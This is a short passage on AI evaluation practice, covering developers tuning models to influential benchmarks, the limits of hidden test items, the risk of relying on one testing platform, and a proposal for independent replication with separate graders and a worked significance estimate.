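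Developers also often optimise their models for influential evaluation frameworks, as NFHA and its co-signatories point out. Some did so for the exact prompt format of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Problems that an influential framework leaves out, such as racial discrimination in housing advice, then get less attention. Hidden test items prevent developers from memorising answers, but not from training on similar tasks. Publication is also easier to stop when all results come from a single platform. The pause in CAISI's reports would have been far more damaging if no other organisation had been testing the same models.

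A sensible compromise is to share task formats, records and most of the software, while a second team checks part of the work with its own code. The second team needs its own grader and its own connection to the model, because a fault in any shared part could go unnoticed by both teams. Suppose each team runs the same 100 items four times, for a combined 800 trials per model. If the model scores around 50% and half of the variance comes from differences between its answers to the same item, a gap of about 5 points between the teams' scores would be statistically significant.
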